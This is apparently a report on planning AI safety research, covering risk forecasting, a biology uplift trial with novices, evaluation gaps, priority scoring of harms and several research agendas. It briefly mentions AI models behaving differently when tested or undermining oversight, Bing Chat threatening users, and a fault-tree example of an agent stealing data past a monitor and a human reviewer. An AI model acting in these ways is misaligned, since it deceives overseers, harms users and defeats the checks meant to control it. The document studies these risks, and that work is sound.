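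Most of these experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful answer, because that takes little computation, although a model could give the same information in many other words. A smaller experiment that sampled whole answers also produced fairly accurate forecasts. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many questions as the test, whereas a forecast from 1,000 questions to a billion uses would have to cover a million times as many. Jones and colleagues also took the test questions and later questions from the same source, so they didn't study what happens when attackers adapt or users find new purposes for a model.

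The same study applied the method to automated auditing, in which one model searches for failures in another. An auditor with a fixed computing budget could have a cheap model write many test questions or an expensive model write fewer but better ones. Across 223 combinations of budget, price and test size, the forecasts were right about which model was more productive 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often overall. Their accuracy rose to 79% when one choice was more than 100 times better than the other.

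The improvement is modest, but useful if it stops an auditor from using the whole budget on the wrong model. The forecasts tended to overestimate the danger slightly, and longer-range forecasts overestimated it more. The experiment used only Anthropic's models, and it measured how well the auditor chose between two searches, so it doesn't show how many failures both searches would miss.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

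The gap between a model's knowledge and what a person can do with it is easiest to see in biology. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models helped beginners do laboratory work. Most forecasters had overestimated the results of this study, the Active Site trial.

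The 153 novices were mostly undergraduates. The 77 in the language-model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked alone on five tasks, three of which were core steps in making a harmless virus that researchers often use to carry genes into cells. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

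Language models made no clear difference to how many participants completed all three core tasks: 5.2% did so with models and 6.6% with only the internet. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Participants with models also finished that task about six days earlier.

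So few people finished the harder tasks that Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could plausibly have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

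The trial was also too small, given how few participants completed the core tasks. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to complete them. At the lower rates observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not rule out a difference that could substantially affect estimates of the risk of an attack.

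Completion rates also miss partial progress. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models reached 21 of them. This suggests that AI helped beginners start and get further, even if they rarely finished within eight weeks. Planners who want early signs of uplift should therefore record progress through such steps, which may change before the final success rate does.

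### From mid-2025 models to newer ones

The trial is good evidence that models with high benchmark scores did not make most beginners competent in 2025. How far this applies to newer models depends on why the participants struggled. One explanation is that laboratory work takes practical skill, which is hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Another is that the models gave bad advice. They often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and beginners would have had trouble noticing these errors.

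How much a better model would help beginners depends on why they fail now. Suppose, hypothetically, that a beginner needs both a correct plan and enough manual skill to succeed. If 20% get a correct plan and 30% of those have the skill, 6% succeed. A better model that gives 80% a correct plan would raise the success rate to 24%. But if 80% already get a correct plan and only 7.5% of those have the skill, 6% also succeed, and even a model that gave everyone a correct plan would raise the rate to only 7.5%.

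In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the mid-2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate. These findings make the trial less reassuring about present systems, but they don't show how much better beginners would now do, because beginners must also understand the advice and carry it out.

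Beginners already gain much more from AI in computer-based biology tasks than in laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose to about three and a half times its original level. On one set of long written virology questions, novices with and without access to the models did about equally well. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work, and may depend on the user's existing expertise. A trial with novices can't establish how much AI helps trained biologists.

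Other features of the trial could make its result too reassuring or too alarming. Participants had only four hours of training in using language models, couldn't study at home and couldn't ask another person for help. A determined attacker would face none of these limits. But participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

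Trials also take much longer to finish than new models take to appear. OpenAI released GPT-5 while this one was still running, and the results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials about every six months, and says a shortage of skilled staff, especially in operations, is a greater obstacle than money. It also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. That is sensible, because a company may have already replaced the tested models by the time the results arrive.

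### Between a test and its effect on society

Even an accurate uplift trial measures only one input to the harm, which also depends on the number of attackers, their access to materials and the response of the authorities. Parry and colleagues questioned forecasters, who thought that if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double. This is a forecast rather than measured evidence, but it shows why a planner shouldn't multiply the expected damage by five after seeing such a result.

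Researchers have done little testing for many harms. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 200 safety evaluations published between January 2018 and December 2023. Most tested only text. Four covered audio output and none covered video, although systems that imitated voices were already available. Few examined how people interact with AI or how it affects institutions. The counts are now old and include only publications in English, so they are better evidence of which tests researchers build first than of which tests exist today.

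Even well-covered subjects had gaps. Of 95 evaluations of offensive content and unfair portrayal of groups, 23% measured the association between two genders and various occupations. Researchers had reused and adapted an existing type of test, which made results easier to compare but left age, disability and religion much less studied.

Developers can test media other than text by converting them to text, but Rauh and colleagues point out that this loses information. For example, a transcript of a fraudulent call might read "Mum, I've had an accident", which is harmless as text. The harm depends on whose voice says it, which a text filter can't detect.

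Harm that builds up as a person uses a system is even harder to test for. A companion chatbot could give a kind and sensible answer to each of 10,000 messages while the user gradually stopped seeing friends. To detect this, researchers would have to follow people for months, preferably with a comparison group, and measure their social lives as well as the chatbot's replies. An effect that is small on average can also matter when many people use a system. If a chatbot with 50 million users led one in a thousand of them to drop a close friend, 50,000 people would be affected, but a study of 500 users would probably find at most one case.

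### Assumptions behind a claim of future safety

If a model fails a dangerous task today, a developer may want to conclude that the next model will be safe too. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out what has to be true for tests to support conclusions of this kind. In plain terms, the main assumptions are:

- Testers have thought of every important way in which the next model could cause harm.
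- A model that fails the test tasks can't cause the same harm by another route.
- Testers have drawn out everything the model can do, including with better instructions, extra training or added tools.
- Certain weaker abilities, which testers can detect, always appear before the dangerous one.
- The time between the warning and the danger is long enough for someone to notice and act.
- Testers keep track of everything that makes models more capable, including data and training methods as well as computing power.
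- Forecasts based on test results are accurate enough to rely on.

Models may behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. Tests that involve people also assume that future users will have skills, tools and motives similar to those of the participants.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify some of these assumptions for deliberate misuse, because testers can compare themselves with human attackers. They see no clear way to do so for systems that cause harm on their own, since these might find routes that no person would consider. They want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. They also say that many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified, so a strict version of the rule could stop much of the work on advanced AI. Publishing the assumptions is much easier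 to defend, because it takes little effort and shows other researchers what to check.

Planners can check the assumption about warning time with simple arithmetic. Suppose an AI agent becomes worrying when it can complete tasks that take a person 8 hours, and dangerous at 16 hours. If the length of task it can complete doubles every four months, an agent that manages 7.9 hours passes today's test, but its successor in six months could manage about 22 hours. A test every six months could therefore miss the warning stage. With a test every two months, the next result would be about 11 hours, which leaves roughly two months to respond. No laboratory trial could run that often, so planners need quick capability evaluations to decide when to start a slower trial.

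## Choosing which harms long-term research should address

Testing and forecasting usually identify more harms worth studying than a funder can afford to research. Suppose a foundation can pay for research on only one of three harms, and each project would cost the same. Harm A is fraud with cloned voices, which already happens. Harm B is an attack by AI agents that shuts down hospital computers across a country for weeks. Harm C is lasting isolation among large numbers of people who use companion apps.

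### Scoring three harms

The planner can compare the projects by estimating five quantities for each:

- **Probability:** the chance that the harm occurs on the scale described.
- **Damage:** how much harm it would do without the project. Here one unit is 1,000 lost years of healthy life, and €50,000 of stolen money counts as one lost year.
- **Success:** the chance that the research produces a remedy that people use.
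- **Share prevented:** how much of the damage a successful remedy would stop.
- **Neglect:** the chance that nobody else would do the same work in time.

All the values below are invented.

| Harm | Probability | Damage | Success | Share prevented | Neglect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Voice-clone fraud | 1.00 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| B. Hospital shutdown | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.20 |
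| C. Isolation from companion apps | 0.60 | 50 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.35 |

The score is the product of the five numbers. On average, the project on companion apps would save 1,350 years of healthy life, and the one on hospitals would save 1,200. Fraud comes last, although it is certain to occur and is the easiest to study, because banks would probably do much of the research themselves.

Judged only by probability and damage, the hospital shutdown would rank far above isolation, at 100 units compared with 30. MIT's Delphi study surveyed experts on only these two quantities, so its results can't show which research would do the most good.

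A sixth criterion, irreversibility, is harder to express as a factor. A bank can refund stolen money, but a patient's death during a shutdown is permanent. The damage figure already includes those deaths, so multiplying it by another number for irreversibility would count them twice. Irreversibility is still a good reason to prefer the hospital project when the scores are close, because a funder who neglects a reversible harm can correct the mistake later.

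### How easily the order changes

If the probability of a hospital shutdown is 0.12 instead of 0.10, the hospital project's score rises to 1.44 and it ranks first. The two projects tie at a probability of 0.1125. Because the score is a product, raising any of the hospital project's other four numbers by 12.5% instead would also produce a tie.

Calculating how far an input must move before the decision changes is a form of sensitivity analysis. Here it shows that the planner shouldn't claim that companion apps are the better choice, since nobody can estimate such numbers to within 12.5%. If each of the hospital project's five numbers could be 25% higher or lower, its score could range from 0.28 to 3.66. The fraud project would need a 69% rise to reach first place, so its lower ranking is somewhat more secure.

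The planner could also pay for better information before choosing. Suppose the probability of a hospital shutdown is either 0.02 or 0.18, depending on whether AI agents can spread between hospitals without help, and both are equally likely. The average is still 0.10, so without a study the foundation would choose companion apps and expect a score of 1.35. If a study showed that the probability was 0.18, the foundation would choose the hospital project instead, which would then score 2.16. If the study showed that it was 0.02, the foundation would still choose companion apps. The average of 2.16 and 1.35 is about 1.76, so the information is worth about 0.4, or 400 years of healthy life.

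A real study might give the right answer only three times in four. If it indicated the higher probability, the hospital project's expected score would be 1.68. The study's information would be worth 0.165. If a project's benefit falls in proportion to its budget, the foundation could spend up to about 11% of its money on such a study. But if the foundation already knew that the probability was between 0.08 and 0.11, the study would be worth nothing, because companion apps would rank first whatever the result.

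Research is most informative when it can show whether a danger exists at all. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call such dangers speculative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different because it mostly reflects how events might unfold, which further observation is unlikely to resolve. Likewise, research is more likely to settle whether AI agents can spread between hospitals than whether anyone will send them.

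### The latest date to start

The scores are valid only if the research results arrive in time. To check this, the planner subtracts the research and adoption times from the time until the harm is expected. If the harm is expected in four years, research takes three years and adoption takes two, the result is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so work should have begun a year ago.

The planner should repeat the calculation for an early arrival. If the harm could come in two years, a five-year project should have begun three years ago. If it started now, it would finish one year late in the expected case and three years late in the early one.

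How much a delay matters depends on the harm. Suppose isolation from companion apps builds up evenly over ten years after it first appears. A project that is one year late cannot prevent a tenth of the damage, so its score falls from 1.35 to about 1.22. If it is three years late, its score falls to about 0.95. The hospital shutdown is a single event, so results that arrive afterwards cannot prevent any of the damage. If half of the shutdown's 10% probability falls within the next five years, the project's score drops from 1.20 to 0.60.

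Harms could realistically arrive early. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar compares two cases from internet history. The research behind Google's search engine took around five years to reach hundreds of millions of users. By 2010, a new method for predicting which links people would click could go from a scientific conference to 700 million Facebook users within months. Many companies now build products around language models, and they can switch to a better model with a software update.

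Criminals may adopt AI faster than most workplaces. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, expect AI to change most workplaces slowly because organisations have to build products and reorganise their work, but note that attackers can skip these steps. In September 2026, after the intrusions by AI agents, they wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. Hospitals, meanwhile, still need years to replace their equipment.

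A late project may still be useful. The foundation could first fund a one-year study of how hospitals keep treating patients when their computers fail. If hospitals could adopt the study's advice within another year, it would come just in time even for the early case. The advice would prevent less damage than a full defence, so the planner should give the study its own row in the table.

### Objections to anticipatory ethics

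Some critics think researchers should do much less "anticipatory ethics", the attempt to identify a technology's moral problems early enough to change the technology. Lazar collects their objections and defends a cautious version of the practice.

One objection, which the philosopher Alfred Nordmann made about nanotechnology in 2007, is that people start to treat speculative premises as facts. An author begins with "if this becomes possible" and works out a disturbing consequence, and a few pages later everyone is discussing what to do about the consequence as though it were no longer hypothetical. If a grant application begins "when AI agents shut down our hospitals", its author has in effect changed the probability in the table from 0.10 to 1, which raises the project's score from 1.2 to 12.

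The record of past predictions partly supports the critics. Lazar recounts how writers saw that the internet could trap people in political echo chambers and warned that it would, but the outcome was much more complicated. He blames technological determinism, the belief that a technology's design determines its effects on society regardless of what people do.

His remedy is to ask which features of a plausible extension of today's systems would make good or bad outcomes more likely, given existing laws, companies and habits, rather than to predict how the world will go. For AI agents, researchers could ask what would happen if a few large platforms controlled them, without claiming that this will happen. This is good practice, but an author can't stop a journalist or a funder from dropping the condition later. Stating the probability every time the damage is mentioned makes that a little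 harder.

A second objection is that when independent researchers plan for extraordinarily powerful models, they lend credibility to companies that want investors to believe their next model will be one. Lazar replies that a conditional projection "cannot plausibly contribute to AI hype", and that accusing someone of hype doesn't refute demonstrated progress. The second point is fair, but the first is too confident. In his own example, critics believed the companies that sold targeted adverts and warned that the adverts would let technology companies control people like puppets, although research had found modest effects at most. Planners can reduce this danger by relying on independent tests and recording which estimates rest only on a developer's word.

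Lazar suspects that some researchers overcompensate, predicting catastrophe partly to avoid sounding like salesmen. Research on only the worst outcomes offers no guidance for the more likely futures in which people survive but society changes permanently.

Despite these objections, Lazar thinks early work is justified, especially when a technology is advancing quickly, could spread soon after its discovery, could turn out very well or very badly, and is still open to influence. His example is discrimination by machine-learning systems that make decisions about people. Researchers showed early that carelessly built systems would be biased, and he credits their warnings with keeping the harm smaller than many had feared. That is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how much discrimination there would have been without the warnings.

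### Whether distant risks distract from present harms

The most widely repeated objection is that focusing on future harms takes attention away from people AI is harming now. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) discusses a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday tomorrow when AI poses risks today. *WHO and artificial intelligence* (2025), an article on global health policy, reports sustained criticism that dramatic stories about AI distract from current harms and hide political motives.

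*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were or how much they would matter.

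Headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people in every group thought more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many hypotheses in the study, this difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce it. The evidence is against a large and reliable distraction effect from a few headlines, but it can't rule out a small one or an effect from years of such coverage.

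The experiments also can't show what happens to funding. Participants can rate every risk highly, but a foundation with a fixed budget has to spend less on one risk to spend more on another. Suppose it moves €4 million of its €10 million budget for image abuse research to the prevention of hospital shutdowns. Its staff may be just as worried about image abuse as before and would give the same survey answers, but the researchers who study it would lose 40% of that funding.

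Distant risks might also attract new money. If a donor who had never funded AI research gave €4 million for work on hospital shutdowns, research on image abuse would lose no funding. To find out whether new or diverted money is more common, researchers would need to compare grants before and after funders took up distant risks and ask where the money would otherwise have gone. They could do the same for scientists' time, which may be harder to replace than money.

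Lazar makes the related point that whether advocacy for one cause weakens another is an empirical question. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Some of these researchers work for advocacy organisations. Their claim, like the experiments, concerns the public more than funders.

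### How much evidence is enough

Researchers who waited for proof of a harm before studying it would favour harms that are easy to prove. Casper and colleagues describe several biases in the available evidence. For example, explicit prejudice in a model's answers is easy to detect, and developers can train it away, while subtler associations between groups and ideas remain. Companies also choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. A good safety record can also be misleading. Before the Challenger disaster of 1986, nine successful launches encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings.

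The same bias affects the three candidate projects. Banks record stolen money every day, but nobody routinely records whether people have stopped seeing their friends. If the foundation funded only the best-documented harm, it would choose fraud, partly because fraud is easier to count.

The more a measure would cost if the feared harm never occurred, the more evidence it needs. In the invented example below, each measure is worthwhile if the probability of the harm is greater than the measure's cost divided by the losses it would prevent.

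| Measure | Cost | Losses prevented if the harm is coming | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research project | €2 million | €200 million | 1% |
| A duty to report incidents | €20 million | €400 million | 5% |
| A ban on releasing certain models | €3 billion | €5 billion | 60% |

Someone can therefore consistently support the research, hesitate about the reporting duty and oppose the ban, all on the same evidence.

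Casper and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, and process rules govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including a register of advanced models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. They argue that if a register covers too many companies, the main downside is some unnecessary paperwork. This argument is convincing for a register but less so for all 15 measures together, since independent assessments take skilled people and time. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest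 developers have already promised to do much of this.

They also criticise Narayanan and Kapoor by name, as part of a broad group that wants strong evidence before policymakers commit themselves. But the two sides agree more than this criticism suggests. Two months later, Narayanan and Kapoor endorsed "evidence-seeking policies" in *AI as Normal Technology* and proposed judging every AI policy partly by whether it helps people gather evidence.

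They still disagree about which mistake to fear more. Casper and colleagues worry about companies using doubt to delay regulation, while Narayanan and Kapoor worry about governments restricting people's freedom for reasons many citizens could reasonably reject. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about AI risk estimates also apply to the table, particularly to the ban, because they argue that restricting access to AI might increase the danger. But they also call for more funding for research on AI risks.

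Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not apply to laws about harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes. Their argument is therefore not a reason for planners to wait for more evidence about image abuse.

### The case for resilience

Instead of trying to work out which catastrophe is most likely, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm and keep its essential functions. They sort the measures into four groups:

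- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the knowledge needed for later action, through research, transparency and technical expertise in government
- preparing specific defences, such as early-warning systems and incident reporting
- spreading AI widely so that defenders can use it too, for instance through competition and openly released models

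They expect the first three groups to help however AI develops. The fourth could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they recommend it with caution and a readiness to change course.

Designing a project to build resilience can change its score. Suppose the hospital project were redesigned to help hospitals keep working after any long computer failure, whether AI agents, human criminals or a faulty update caused it. If the chance of such a failure from any cause were 0.25, and the other four numbers stayed the same, the score would rise from 1.2 to 3.0. The project would also depend less on forecasts about AI.

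Strengthening defences while keeping access open can work, as it did in computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and improved their updates, without access to computers being restricted. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that, for a time, fifteen-year-olds could take down major websites. They expect AI-assisted attacks to pose a real risk to schools, hospitals and power grids because many are poorly defended.

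They also explain that governments have done too little about resilience because it is harder to achieve than a restriction on a few AI companies. It needs money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government has trouble providing. This difficulty is a practical weakness in their own proposal, because a defence can't protect hospitals that can't afford to install it. It would lower the hospital project's chance of success in the table.

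Some harms could also be impossible for society to recover from, or would overwhelm defences designed for present systems. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, calls its disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". The group expects AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, ending with models so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will no longer apply. If that happened, a hospital's backup plan would matter much less than whether anyone could still control the AI.

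### Who sets the values

The scores depend on values as well as facts. The planner assumed that losing €50,000 is as bad as losing a year of healthy life. A pensioner who lives on her savings might put the figure at €25,000, and no experiment could show which figure is correct. Using hers doubles the estimated damage from fraud, which raises the fraud project's score from 0.8 to 1.6 and moves it from last place to first.

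Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some people consider extinction almost immeasurably bad because it would prevent all future human lives. If a planner treated the damage from extinction as infinite, any project with the slightest chance of preventing it would outrank every project aimed at other harms, and better evidence could never change that ranking.

The funder's staff and the experts they consult usually choose these values, often without noticing. Casper and colleagues warn that AI researchers are mostly English-speaking men, wealthier than most people and more likely to benefit from new technology. They cite work showing that Western debates about fairness in AI concentrate on race and gender, while in India caste, religion and language also matter a great deal. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) argues that neither the focus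 on extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes the dangers for poorer countries. It mentions Kenya, where misinformation campaigns were already a problem before large language models. The foundation should therefore ask people who might suffer each harm to help set the weights, ideally before anyone has calculated the scores, because people are tempted to adjust a weight once they see how it affects a favourite project.

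Each member of a selection panel should also fill in the table alone. When two members' rankings differ, they can swap one column at a time to find which one causes the difference. If adopting the value the pensioner places on money moves fraud to the top of another member's list, their dispute is about values, and more data on fraud won't settle it. If the ranking changes only when they swap estimates of the probability of a hospital shutdown, research might settle the dispute. The panel can then publish both rankings and the source of the disagreement, which an average would hide.

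People with very different expectations about AI may agree on more than they think. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) was written jointly by members of both camps. At a two-day workshop that July, participants had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The essay's co-writers all want developers to be open about their safety measures, independent auditors to test advanced systems, and governments to build the expertise to follow the industry. They still disagree widely about the longer term, but have begun working together on measurements that could show early which of their two predicted futures is developing.

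## Writing and revising the research agenda

Once a funder has chosen a harm to focus on, researchers still have to decide what to study first and what would make them change their plans. A research agenda records these decisions so that people can later check whether the reasons for them still hold.

### From one harm to five questions

Researchers can ask how common a harm is (measurement), why it happens (causes), how to stop it (prevention), how to notice it early (detection) and how to help people afterwards (recovery). The table applies these questions to fraud with cloned voices. All its figures are invented.

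| Question | Assumption | Result sought | User | Lead time | Indicator that changes the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measurement:** How many people lose money to a cloned voice each year? | Victims can tell that the voice was fake | A yearly rate with a margin of error | Bank regulators | 12 months | Over 30% of victims can't tell: use bank records instead |
| **Causes:** Do people pay because of the voice or the urgency? | Volunteers react like victims | The share of payments that the voice adds | Writers of public warnings | 18 months | The voice adds under 10%: study urgency |
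| **Prevention:** Does an hour's delay make people cancel? | People use the hour to call their relative | Cancellation rates for honest and fraudulent payments | Banks | 24 months | Two large banks introduce delays first: evaluate theirs |
| **Detection:** Can banks spot the accounts that receive the money? | Gangs reuse accounts | A warning rule with few false alarms | Fraud teams | 18 months | Accounts receive under three payments on average: look for another sign |
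| **Recovery:** What helps victims afterwards? | Victims come forward | A support service that works | Victim charities | 24 months | Under 20% accept help: find out why first |

A false assumption can ruin a study long before it produces results. If victims can't tell whether a voice was fake, the survey will measure their guesses. A pilot with 50 victims could reveal this problem within weeks.

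Researchers should also ask the intended user what result would change their behaviour. Suppose a fraud team would freeze accounts automatically only if a detection rule wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 1,000 honest customers. The study then needs at least 3,000 honest accounts, because even no wrong flags in a smaller sample could not show that the rule met that standard.

### Dividing the budget

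An agenda should cover both documented and plausible harms. Research limited to documented harms always starts after people have suffered, and research limited to plausible harms may help nobody. A foundation with €10 million might begin with €5.5 million for documented harms, €3.5 million for plausible harms and €1 million for open-ended search, though these figures are invented and the right split depends on what other funders do. The foundation has to set aside the search money in advance. Nobody can estimate the probability or damage of a harm that hasn't been identified, so a search project would lose every comparison based on priority scores.

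Documented harms don't always need new science. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes three kinds of problem: those that lack a scientific consensus, practices that conflict with established risk management, and known solutions that organisations apply badly. More laboratory work will do little when organisations already have a solution but don't use it. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that an area with few listed problems may be one that researchers understand too poorly to describe. That is a good reason to direct some of the search money there.

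Long projects should address questions that outlast individual models. "Does this chatbot flatter its users?" may be out of date within months, while "How does a year of flattery change the way people handle disagreements?" will probably still matter. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, written for outside researchers, includes two questions that aren't tied to a product: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they may attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Tests of particular models are still useful as cheap, repeated measurements within a longer study.

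### The 2026 Singapore Consensus

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents an international agenda that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to write. The contributors included AI developers, government safety institutes, academics and civil society groups. The organisers combined research proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* and other lists of priorities. They sent a draft to a 14-member steering committee and to participants in a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026, revised it over several rounds of comments, and published it in July.

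The document covers technical research on general-purpose AI and leaves out research on policy. It singles out three groups of priorities in response to the past year's developments:

- preventing and withstanding misuse, especially cyberattacks, sexual imagery and biological or chemical weapons
- making open-weight models safer, since anyone can download and alter them and they are only an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models
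- developing tests and controls that still work when a model recognises a test or undermines human oversight

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires.

The 2025 edition divided research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition adds a fourth, societal resilience, which covers monitoring how AI spreads and how people use it, responding to incidents, and building infrastructure for agents, such as a way to identify them. Casper and Mindermann write that the new edition "draws out" resilience as its own section, so the change may be partly one of emphasis.

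Casper and Mindermann's main reason for the change is that growing numbers of incidents show that prevention alone is not enough. Some of the growth figures need care. For example, they cite an estimate that realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse increased by over 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. A rise that large usually means that the starting number was very small, and it may partly reflect better detection. A stronger reason, which doesn't depend on counting incidents, is that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and nobody can recall it. They add that societies get few chances to practise recovering from AI disruptions, so dealing with today's cyberattacks also prepares them for worse ones.

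They also say that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives were too weak to make companies act. They consider the science on image abuse comparatively mature and see standardisation and adoption as the main obstacles. A funder who read only the headings might pay for another detector when it would be better to help companies adopt an existing one.

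The executive summary gives no budgets or deadlines and doesn't rank the priorities, and the contributors disagreed about their order. They also wrote in English about a technology that an estimated 6.8 billion people don't use. The consensus is good evidence that many specialists consider these subjects important, but a planner still has to choose among them.

### A government agenda and a developer's plan

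The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, released its research agenda on 6 May 2025, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). The institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives three grounds for choosing a risk: it could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, the most advanced AI makes it much worse, and a government body is well placed to find solutions. The institute works on cyberattacks, dangerous uses of science, other crime, autonomous systems, societal resilience and AI's influence on people.

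The institute discloses many of its foresight methods. It writes threat models with the police and the Home Office, and it borrows fault tree analysis from the nuclear and aviation industries. In a fault tree, analysts start with a failure and work down through the combinations of events that could cause it. Suppose an AI agent can steal data only if an automated monitor and a human reviewer both miss the attempt. The monitor misses 10% of attempts and the reviewer misses 20%. If the two are independent, 2% of attempts succeed. If the reviewer looks only at cases the monitor has flagged, every attempt the monitor misses succeeds, which is 10% of them. The institute also drafts "safety case sketches", outlines of an argument that a system is safe, to find out which evidence is missing.

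AISI doesn't explain how it weighed its three grounds against each other or how it divides its money. It mentions horizon scanning without describing its sources or procedure, and gives no deadlines or indicators. It withholds some methods and nearly all its work on dangerous science because they are sensitive. That is reasonable for details that could help an attacker, but the conditions for ending a project would rarely help one.

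The agenda also depends on access to new models, which companies grant voluntarily. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. In October, a minister confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation. An agenda that stated this assumption could add an indicator, such as three months without access, and a response, such as moving staff to open-weight models.

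AISI's work has also changed since the agenda came out. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that AISI will help develop ways to contain incidents caused by AI agents. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that AISI has published guidance on gaps in the evaluation of advanced models. The government has promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A dated list of changes would show readers which parts of the agenda still apply.

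Anthropic keeps such a list for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that has its own section in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). On 19 October 2026 the roadmap contained five dated goals:

| Goal | Target date |
|---|---|
| Publish a proposal on independent evaluators who work inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 |
| Automate investigations of attempts to misuse its models | 1 January 2027 |
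| Keep central records of its critical AI development and use AI to check them | 1 January 2027 |
| Publish policy options for the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 |
| Improve security in many areas at once | 1 July 2027 |

Anthropic's *Previous goals* preserves each goal's original wording, target date and, for most goals, Anthropic's confidence of success. In February 2026, Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that by January 2027 it could match the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses, at finding ways around its safeguards. It reported success in October. It had also postponed part of a security project from May to September to free staff for more urgent work. The record lets outsiders distinguish goals that Anthropic met from goals that it changed.

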